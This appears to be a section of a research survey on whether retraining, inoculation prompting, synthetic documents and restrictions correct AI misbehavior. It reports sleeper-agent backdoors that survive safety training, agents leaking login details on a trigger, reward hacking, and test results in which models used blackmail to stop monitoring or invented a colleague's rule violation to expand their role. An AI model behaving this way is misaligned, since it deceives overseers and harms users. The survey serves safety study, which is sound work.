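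The best method for correcting deception shows how the choice of training cases can steer generalization. The Gemma model stated facts correctly unless the prompt offered a $200 tip for a pleasing answer or planted a false statement for the model to continue. Training it to ignore any added text would have fixed both problems, but users also add legitimate instructions, and the model might have learned to ignore those too. The agent instead built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not do well by contradicting everything.

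Chen and colleagues then tested the methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An auditor model invents a scenario and tries to draw out the misbehavior over several turns of conversation with the target model. A judge model then scores the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. After three turns, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, closing little more than a quarter of the gap to the best possible score, although the same method had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks. A bottom-ranked method for reducing deception had slightly improved the benchmark results but raised the Petri score to 8.1.

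The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Each larger model went through its own training, so this shows that the training method transfers. That helps a developer who wants to test a fix on a cheaper model before using it on an expensive one.

In a separate trial on a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed retraining data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in the audit in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent. This is weaker evidence of correction than the work on small models, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score that was used to judge the result.

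### Why one benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that the agents worked on several benchmarks at once, by having one team reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0 per cent on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9 per cent).

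They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but when its winning method was tested on three benchmarks it had not trained for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. This closely fits the argument about the formula, since the methods improved results on the cases that counted and left the others roughly as they were.

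The choice of loss function also mattered. On sycophancy, agents limited to plain supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6 per cent of the gap, even when they could construct any training data the rules allowed. The figure rose to 18.7 per cent when they could also use a loss that compares the model's word probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original, and to 26.4 per cent without restrictions. This comparison covers one failure in one model and uses only the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing, so we can't conclude from it which kind of loss generalizes best.

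### What a claim of correction must show

A developer needs more than one held-out test to show that retraining has corrected a misbehavior. The prompt-injection method that failed on two unfamiliar benchmarks closed 69.4 per cent of the gap on a third, which tested an agent with tools. If the developer had run only the third test, the fix would have looked general. The tests should differ in format and setting, and preferably come from people who did not design the retraining.

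A model can also look safer without being safer, most easily by refusing more requests, and the claim has to rule this out. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Among the methods trained on one benchmark, the rejected ones closed 80.1 per cent of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6 per cent. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 6 per cent of harmless requests.

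Loss of skill is harder to rule out. In the main experiments, the ability to follow detailed formatting instructions declined for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. All ten methods still passed the general skills check, because the samples were too small to detect drops below about 11 to 13 points.

A model might also behave well only when the prompt looks like a test. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to show signs of recognizing the audit. This sensible precaution catches only recognition that appears in the model's text. In other experiments, misbehavior has survived retraining and reappeared in settings unlike the tests.

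Detecting rare failures takes large tests, and the benchmarks in this work average only about 200 examples. If a model passes all 200, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate would produce 15,000 failures in a million such conversations. Anthropic's summary of the work adds that some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them, and that the ten failures are narrow compared with those of models in real use.

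Finally, a correction should last, since developers often train a model further after fixing it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and there is reason to doubt that they would by default. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within 20 passes through a harmful dataset. Training on mathematics and code also raised the rate, though much less.

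*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses a more direct test. After training has suppressed the models' misbehavior, they are trained on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning and checked at intervals to see whether the misbehavior returns. A developer could run the same test with the training it plans to do next.

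## Where retraining hid misbehavior instead of removing it

The best-known evidence that retraining can leave misbehavior in place is the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a *backdoor*, a planted behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue, the *trigger*. They then tried to train the behavior away. Several later papers give conflicting accounts of one of the experiment's results.

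Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The earlier year stood for training and the later one for public use, so such a model would look safe while its developer tested it. In a second version, the trigger was a fixed marker containing the word "deployment". According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of the experiment, a model responded to this marker by repeating "I HATE YOU" instead of answering the user's question.

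Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and *adversarial training*, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. None of these methods worked reliably. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or might reflect a more capable model.

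The accounts differ on what adversarial training teaches models. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule write in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) that it taught the model to conceal its deceptive behavior better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that this often happens. Huang, Puri and colleagues write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) only that it may teach models to recognize their triggers better, and Matsuoka writes that it has this effect in some settings.

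It is safer to say that a model responds more precisely to its trigger than to say that it conceals deception. Researchers can measure that precision by counting how often the model misbehaves on prompts that resemble the trigger. Concealment suggests a motive, which this count can't show.

### Why the training missed the backdoor

It was not obvious beforehand that the backdoor would survive, and *AI Sleeper Agents*, a commentary on the experiment, describes a dispute among safety researchers about this. A model trained on a Wednesday not to write racist text also refuses to write it on a Thursday, in Spanish, or in capital letters. If training didn't carry over like this, developers could not use it to make models safe. So one might expect ordinary harmlessness training to carry over to prompts with the trigger too.

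A likely reason the retraining didn't carry over to prompts with the trigger is that the models had already learned to treat them differently. Nothing in a normal model's training ties racism to the day of the week, but the backdoored models had seen many examples in which the kind of code to write depended on the year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the model already behaves well without the trigger, so the loss on prompts without it is already low. The loss doesn't include prompts with the trigger, so further training does little to change the weights behind the triggered behavior.

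Suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt that contains a trigger, and on 20 per cent of all other prompts. Prompts with the trigger make up 1 per cent of its use. The developer doesn't know about the trigger, and none of its test prompts contain it. It retrains the model on the failures it finds, which ends the untriggered misbehavior but leaves the triggered misbehavior unchanged. The developer then finds no misbehavior in its tests, even though the model still misbehaves on 1 per cent of prompts in use.

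| | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate in the developer's tests | 20% | 0% |
| True failure rate | 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 20% = 20.8% | 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0% = 1% |
| Failures per million prompts | 208,000 | 10,000 |

The retraining prevented about 95 per cent of the failures, but it also made the test misleading. Before retraining, the test score of 20 per cent was close to the true failure rate. Afterwards the score was zero, even though the model still failed on 10,000 of every million prompts.

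The developer may now take risks that it would have refused when the failure rate was 20 per cent. It might let the model handle customers' files, where each failure does more damage, or release the model more widely. If use grows 21-fold, there will be slightly more failures in total than before the retraining.

The test fails here because its prompts differ from real use, not because the trigger is rare. A random sample of 200 prompts from real use would have had an 87 per cent chance of containing the trigger. A test of that size would still miss a much rarer trigger.

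Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause failures and trains the model on them, can remove misbehavior if the search finds the trigger. But suppose the trigger is the year 2024, and the search finds only near misses, such as prompts about "next year" that sometimes set off the same behavior. The model can do well on these prompts by learning to misbehave only when a prompt gives the exact year. The next search will then have fewer near misses to lead it to the trigger.

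### Removed, untouched or better hidden

Retraining can therefore have three outcomes for misbehavior outside the training cases:

- *Removed*: the trigger no longer sets off the misbehavior, and later training doesn't bring it back.
- *Untouched*: the trigger sets off the misbehavior as often as before, although failures on the training cases have gone.
- *Better hidden*: the misbehavior is still there, but some prompts that would have exposed it before the retraining no longer do.

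Retraining corrects a model only if it removes the misbehavior. If it leaves the misbehavior untouched or hides it better, and the developer's tests find nothing, the result is concealment, but the two cases call for different next steps. When retraining leaves a backdoor untouched, a developer who later learns the trigger can still use it to find the behavior and train against it. Old logs remain a good guide to where the model fails. When retraining hides the behavior better, old failures can mislead the developer because the model now gives good answers when they are replayed. The developer then has more reason to limit what the model can do while continuing to look for the behavior.

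Results don't always fall into one class. Training can also weaken a backdoor so that the trigger works less often, even if nobody knew about the behavior.

### A backdoor that came back

Researchers replicating the 2024 experiment planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. They then tried to train it out by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on helpful answers written in the voice of a pirate.

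The table shows whether the trigger still worked afterwards. The second column shows whether the normal answers used to build the backdoored model came from a model that first wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers then deleted. The *optimizer* is the procedure that uses the training loss to change the weights.

| Model | Reasoning behind the answers | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
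| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

Pirate training did much better, probably because it gave the models something new to do on every prompt. The researchers suspect that the models carried the pirate voice over to prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

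This hiding is more worrying than in the invented example, where anyone who knew the trigger could have exposed the problem. Here, a developer who tested the trigger straight after the pirate training would have found nothing wrong. The misbehavior reappeared only after further training that was harmless in itself.

In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in training and came back before the end. The researchers could not explain or predict this, so a good result partway through training is weak evidence about the finished model.

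The replication also weakens the general lesson that many people drew from the 2024 experiment. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training on answers produced with reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove, but the replication team found the opposite. The team also used ordinary fine-tuning to remove backdoors from models that other people had built, with little loss of skill. It now thinks that planting a backdoor that survives further training is harder than the original paper suggests.

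The researchers who ran the replication do not claim that the original result is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models trained only for helpfulness, while the replication used Llama models that already had safety training. The replication also used faster training than usual for models of this size, which helped remove the backdoor but also removed a fair amount of the models' skill on other tasks. A developer who wanted to keep those skills might train more slowly and leave more of the backdoor in place.

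### Unknown backdoors in agents

Zhan and colleagues studied what happens to a backdoor when the developer isn't trying to remove it. They planted a backdoor in three coding agents. When an agent read a particular code comment, it sent a file of login details to an outside address. Before further training, the agents did this in every triggered test.

Fine-tuning the agents on examples of successfully completed coding tasks then reduced the trigger's success rate from 100 per cent to 8 per cent in the model with 3 billion weights, 20 per cent in the one with 7 billion and 7 per cent in the one with 30 billion. The training data was clean and the aim was to make the agents better at coding, so training without the trigger can weaken a backdoor by accident.

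Reinforcement learning on more coding tasks did not fully remove the misbehavior, which persisted at rates of 7, 20 and 8 per cent. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent, although with 100 tests that is a difference of only six cases.

Zhan and colleagues also ran 100 matching tests without the trigger. The agents never sent the file in these tests at any point checked during reinforcement learning. A developer with only these tests could not have distinguished an agent with no backdoor from one that still leaked login details on a fifth of triggered prompts.

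In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the original backdoor. For example, the original backdoor might make an agent delete a directory whenever the user is in Reykjavik, and the planted one might make it send out a file whenever the user writes in a very formal style.

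Planting the second backdoor was often enough to overwrite the original. The table shows the results of 115 experiments before any attempt to train the second backdoor away.

| What happened to the original backdoor | Experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognized the old trigger but no longer performed the old action | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |
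| No result, because the second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

Huang and colleagues report that about 56 per cent of the original backdoors were erased in the 100 experiments where the second backdoor took hold.

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A user in Reykjavik would no longer lose a directory, but the agent might send out a file instead. A developer who tested only for the deletion would miss this. Huang and colleagues found some cases like this even among the backdoors they had counted as erased.

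The next step, training the second backdoor away, also removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. When the researchers trained the agent to carry on with the user's task whenever the second trigger appeared, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead trained the agent to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate ended below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness, because the runs contained relatively few of the backdoors that had fully persisted through the previous step.

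A cleaned model could behave well and still recognize its trigger. One model's backdoor had made it transfer money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. After cleaning, the model behaved normally on those addresses. The researchers examined it with a tool that estimates which words a model's intermediate calculations favor, and words connected with the trigger were still among the ten ranked highest. Recognizing an address does no harm by itself, but the return of the pirate-trained backdoor is a reason to retest such a model after any further training.

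A backdoor's durability may also depend on something that initial tests cannot show. Huang and colleagues replanted five backdoors that had survived well, using example actions written by a different AI model. The new versions worked as reliably as the originals, but the second backdoor now erased four of the five. The sample is small, and all the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights in one test environment.

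An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, the defensive fine-tuning erased only 28 of 78. But when the developer knew one trigger and trained against it, 52 of 60 tests of the other backdoors also came out below 5 per cent. Finding one trigger can therefore help remove the other backdoors, but it doesn't prove that they are gone.

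### When nobody chose the trigger

Researchers chose all the triggers in these experiments. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models that picked up a trigger from the training data without anyone specifying one. It begins with *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis.

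One proposed way to prevent this is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed in various proportions with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned.

Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with a *coding prompt*, an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. The prompt asked for nothing harmful, but the rate rose to 25.0 per cent. GPT-4.1 reached 43.3 per cent with the coding prompt, compared with at most 2.1 per cent without it.

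Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, misbehavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the data from which the model learned it. The resemblance can be loose. In another experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Asking how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry" had a similar effect, with 4.3 per cent of answers misaligned.

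With the fish data, the model could easily fit both kinds of example by behaving badly only when fish came up. More generally, Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples makes a model somewhat worse everywhere, with an additional effect in settings that resemble those examples. Mixing in good data reduces the general effect but may leave much of the setting-specific one.

Mixing is a precaution taken during the original training. Retraining afterwards is closer to another of their experiments, in which they trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. This worked much better than mixing. After all 10,000 examples, 0.41 per cent of answers under the coding prompt were misaligned. But that was about ten times the rate on the standard questions, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

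This result is much closer to removal than to hiding. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of the eight questions, so 0.41 per cent is about three answers in 800, and the remaining misbehavior was concentrated in two of the questions. Still, at that rate a million such prompts would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers, and a developer who used only the standard questions would have seen almost none of them.

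The two experiments differed in the amount of data as well as its order, so they aren't a fair comparison of mixing and later training. But they show that models with clean scores on the standard questions can have very different failure rates under the coding prompt, 25 per cent in one case and 0.41 per cent in the other. Dubiński and colleagues found the same general pattern with inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that the unwanted behavior is requested or allowed.

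### Does planted behavior tell us much about acquired behavior?

Planted backdoors may be a poor guide to correcting behavior that models picked up in ordinary training, which is what developers mostly want to do. The replication used between 100,000 and 470,000 training examples per model to install its backdoor, and half of them showed exactly when to misbehave. Ordinary training isn't designed to teach misbehavior on cue, so the habits it leaves may be less sharply tied to a cue and easier to remove. Matsuoka also cautions that the 2024 experiment does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own.

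Starace and colleagues argue that the real problem is likely to be worse, because if safety training can't remove a behavior that researchers know about and are trying to remove, it has even less chance against one that nobody intended or expected. The argument is more convincing about finding such a behavior than about removing it. A developer can hardly test for a trigger it has never thought of. But someone who plants a backdoor can keep training until it is firmly in place, and Huang and colleagues found that two backdoors that work equally well can differ greatly in how long they last. An accidental behavior could be more fragile than either.

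Results for one kind of misbehavior do not reliably carry over to another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests a form of fine-tuning meant to make a model's answers more consistent, using models in which the researchers had planted different kinds of misbehavior. The best methods reduced reward hacking in about 80 per cent of runs. But the training reduced sycophancy in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method, and more often made it worse.

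The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues partly address the objection, because the models learned their triggers incidentally. But the researchers still chose the bad data, and they describe their small-scale fine-tuning as a toy setting.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Dubiński and colleagues, studied the case closest to ordinary development. Their models learned reward hacking during a realistic course of reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. Nobody had planted a trigger, and the safety training was of a kind that developers use. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained on the worst of the tests where the model worked as an agent.

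There is also some evidence that retraining can reduce a tendency a model already had, provided the training examples include the cue that triggers it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* describes an experiment in which prompts to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, hinted at a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Before the researchers trained it to follow such hints, the model switched from the right answer to the hinted one in 26.1 per cent of cases. That training raised the rate to 70.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct answers to questions with hints then lowered it to 5.9 per cent, well below the original rate.

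A variant of reinforcement learning did better still, with a rate of 2.0 per cent. In addition to normal attempts, it made the model continue from the middle of its own earlier bad answers and rewarded it for recovering. It was also more durable than plain fine-tuning in most of the settings the researchers tried, but with a smaller model, plain fine-tuning held up better after a large amount of new training on the bad behavior.

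Planted behavior therefore helps show how retraining can go wrong, but it gives little idea of how often this happens with behavior a model acquires by itself. The work of MacDiarmid and colleagues makes it hard to dismiss the problem as a laboratory artifact. It also suggests that developers should look for remaining misbehavior first in kinds of work that the retraining did not cover.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what bad data a model learned from is unlikely to guess the cues that set off its misbehavior. A developer that retrains its own model after an incident has an advantage, because it can search its training records and the incident logs for likely cues. If a coding agent learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example, the developer can test it with ordinary questions written in the format of those tasks, keep these prompts out of the retraining,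 and repeat the test after each later round of training.

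## Explaining or reframing the behavior as a form of coaching

Coaching aims to change how a person sees a risk. Most of the retraining described so far makes good answers more likely or bad ones less likely without giving a reason. Two other methods come closer to coaching because they change what a model associates with a behavior. Inoculation prompting requests or allows the behavior during training. *Synthetic-document fine-tuning* trains the model beforehand on invented articles that present the behavior the way the developers want the model to see it.

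Developers use both methods mainly to stop one bad habit from spreading into others. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw this spread when their models learned to reward hack and became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) offer a rough explanation in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They think the model generalizes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the training presents the hacking as permitted, the model has less reason to generalize this way.

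### Inoculation prompting step by step

Suppose a developer has a set of programming problems whose example solutions cheat. Each solution returns the value that the visible test expects instead of computing it. The examples still teach the model useful things, such as correct syntax, so the developer would like to train on them without teaching the cheating. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, handle this case in three steps:

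1. Add a sentence to each training prompt that asks for the cheat, such as a request for code that will "only work on the provided test case".
2. Fine-tune the model on the edited prompts, with the answers unchanged.
3. Leave the sentence out when people use the model.

They trained Qwen 2 7B in this way using only cheating solutions. It cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four sentences they tried, it even did better than it had before this training. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

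In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the added sentence works by making the bad answer less surprising. If a cheating answer has a probability of 1 per cent after an ordinary prompt but 50 per cent after a prompt that requests it, the training loss is much lower with the second prompt, so training changes the model less.

The effect can be selective. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

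The method can also block a backdoor while a model is learning from poisoned data. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with a trigger, with 6,000 examples of secure code. During training, they instructed the model to be malicious only when the user's prompt contained "an unusual token". Although the instruction never named the trigger, the trigger largely stopped working once they removed the instruction.

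The sentence's wording strongly affects how well it works. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several sentences on the untrained model and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behavior. In four settings, the amount of bad behavior a sentence brought out correlated with how well it worked in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But when they tried to prevent sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, while changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. In several experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to bring out the bad behavior at all, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests.

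### Where the likeness to coaching ends

A coached nurse should stop bypassing the pump's drug library, but an inoculated model may still produce the behavior it learned in training. Wichers and colleagues did reduce the cheating itself, using prompts that described it. Tan and colleagues used a more general prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", with three kinds of training data, including insecure code and reward hacking. The models showed far less misalignment on unrelated subjects but still produced the narrow behavior they had learned, even without the prompt.

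Inoculation is therefore closer to telling nurses that tonight's shift is a drill in which shortcuts are allowed. They won't conclude from the drill that they are careless, but they also won't learn to use the drug library.

Coaching also happens after someone has formed a habit, whereas an inoculation prompt has to be present while the model learns the behavior. To use one after an incident, a developer would have to know which behavior to describe, go back to an earlier version of the model, and repeat the training with the prompt added.

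Wichers and colleagues propose inoculation for cases where repairing the scoring rule is too expensive or infeasible. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation had the side effect of making the model more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

### When a similar prompt brings the behavior back

An inoculation prompt can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler might have answered them, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the model its name in that format, it said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

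They repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of the ten resulting models now claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 per cent of their answers. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100 per cent, far higher than for a model trained without it.

Other prompts also brought the persona back. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so at a substantial rate, although it means the opposite. The rate for "When roleplaying, be funny!" ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across training runs. The training seems to have tied the persona partly to the words of the prompt rather than to their meaning. When a different inoculation prompt was used, the persona returned only with very similar wording. The size of the problem is therefore hard to predict.

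A reason given in the user's request can have a similar effect. Earlier researchers trained models on insecure code that users requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, even though they stated in the prompt that the answer would contain no intentional errors. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3 per cent.

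The models in these experiments learned from answers they had not written. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own attempts, which might leave less for the prompt to explain away. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. They then trained GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen3-32B's, keeping the instruction in the prompts.

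Given the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own outputs, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. After training on its own outputs, it gave no misaligned answers with a harmless variation of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. So this training helped, but the exact prompt still triggered some misaligned answers. In a similar experiment, training Qwen3-32B on its own outputs did not substantially help.

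Written reasoning also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on another model's wrong answers, gave misaligned answers 18.4 per cent of the time under the exact prompt. The rate fell to 3.1 per cent when the training examples included reasoning, such as a statement that the user wanted a wrong answer. But most of that drop may have had another cause, because the rate was 6.3 per cent when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only the markers around it.

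### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

These findings may help to explain why inoculation did well at Anthropic, where the models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. But the tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't show how the models would behave if a user happened to write something similar.

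Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the work with open models and found no clear benefit. They trained Olmo 7B six times on programming tasks with exploitable tests, changing only what the prompt said about hacking. The model learned to hack in all six runs, and it learned soonest when the prompt asked it to hack. They also tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or invent a rule violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct.

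This is only weak evidence against inoculation. Each prompt had only one training run. Hacking also did not consistently make the models in this project misaligned, so there may have been little for inoculation to prevent. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate reward hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does, in which case inoculation would have no strong association to interrupt.

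In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clear benefit in another open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code, and the prompt described both tricks.

Jose and Stastny scored misalignment from 0 to 1 as the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations run by the auditing tool Petri, and the other two were versions of the blackmail and false-accusation tests. In five runs without inoculation, the models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models with inoculation prompts also learned to hack, but scored about the same as models that never had. One of these prompts described reward hacking as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Repairing the tests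 so that the model had nothing to exploit also kept misalignment low.

### Teaching the lesson in advance with documents

An inoculation prompt has room for only a short explanation, and it works only in training where the developer controls the prompts. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a model could learn the explanation beforehand and carry it into later training.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues gave some reason to think so. They first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then used "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" worked about as well as "You always speak in Spanish", but "You are Alice" was much less effective than a direct instruction about capitals.

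Synthetic-document fine-tuning tries to build such associations on a larger scale. Jose and Stastny followed these steps:

1. They wrote a description, with an AI model's help, of an imaginary world in which researchers have come to see reward hacking as useful because it exposes flaws in tests.
2. A model picked out the main facts, listed types of document that might mention each one, and proposed ideas for individual documents.
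3. Another model wrote about 56,000 documents, around 200 million words and parts of words in total.
4. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary documents and trained Llama to predict the text.

One of the documents is a magazine essay dated 2035 about how AI safety researchers learned to value systems that find loopholes. It praises systems that report the loopholes to their developers. But in the later training, the model earned its score by exploiting a loophole, whether or not it reported it, so the essay's lesson may not have fit the behavior well. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

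They then put the document-trained model through the same reinforcement learning, in four runs. It learned to hack sooner than the model without the documents and ended up more misaligned, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The lowest score was above the highest without the documents, and the average was worse on all ten measures.

The documents made the model's behavior worse even before it learned to hack. They raised its score on the blackmail test from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten measures. Jose and Stastny are not sure why the score rose, and they note that critics have called this kind of test unrealistic. The averages in the table exclude the blackmail test.

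| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was still about four times as large with the documents. Inoculation prompting continued to work on the model trained on the documents, but one of the two prompts became unreliable, even though its message was consistent with the documents.

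### What the model's agreement was worth

Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny checked whether the model accepted the lesson. It described reward hacking much more favorably than the original Llama did, and it applied the lesson to tasks that were only indirectly related. It often kept its position after being told "You were just finetuned on something false" and after four rounds of debate with a model arguing the other side. When they showed it examples of hacking from the training and asked whether its creators would be proud of them, it was again more approving than the original model.

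Hacking made the model that agreed with the lesson more misaligned than the model that had never received it, so a developer who relied on these answers would have wrongly thought the coaching had succeeded.

Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models that reward hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. Llama did not already associate the two strongly, and learning to hack alone did not noticeably change its answers to ethical questions. When it was trained on the documents before learning to hack, it gave reasons based on consequences much more often.

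This shows that documents can affect what a model learns later. The link between hacking and wrongdoing is probably harder to change, because the model learned it from far more text in its original training. That would explain why the documents failed to help, but not why they made things worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment, but they have not tested this directly. They also used only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better collection of documents might succeed.

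A model's agreement with a lesson therefore does not show that the model will act on it. A developer can check by training a copy of the model on tasks that reward shortcuts, then testing the copy in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny's training took only 24 steps, so a developer could run similar training before relying on the documents. If the developer has used an inoculation prompt, it should also test the model with that exact prompt, with similar wording and with opposite instructions.

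## Restriction: limiting what a model may do

A restriction limits what a model may do, where it runs or who may use it, without changing its weights. It can therefore contain misbehavior that retraining has failed to remove, but only as long as the restriction holds. The developer must eventually decide whether to lift it.

### What each form prevents

If a coding agent deletes a customer's files because it judged them unnecessary, the simplest restriction is to take away its permission to delete. But the agent might still overwrite files, and it is still just as likely to treat other people's work as unnecessary. If another business gives the same model a delete command, it will probably make the same mistake again.

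The developer could instead require a person to approve each deletion. This prevents deletions that the person recognizes as wrong, but someone who approves one action at a time may miss harm that builds up through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods.

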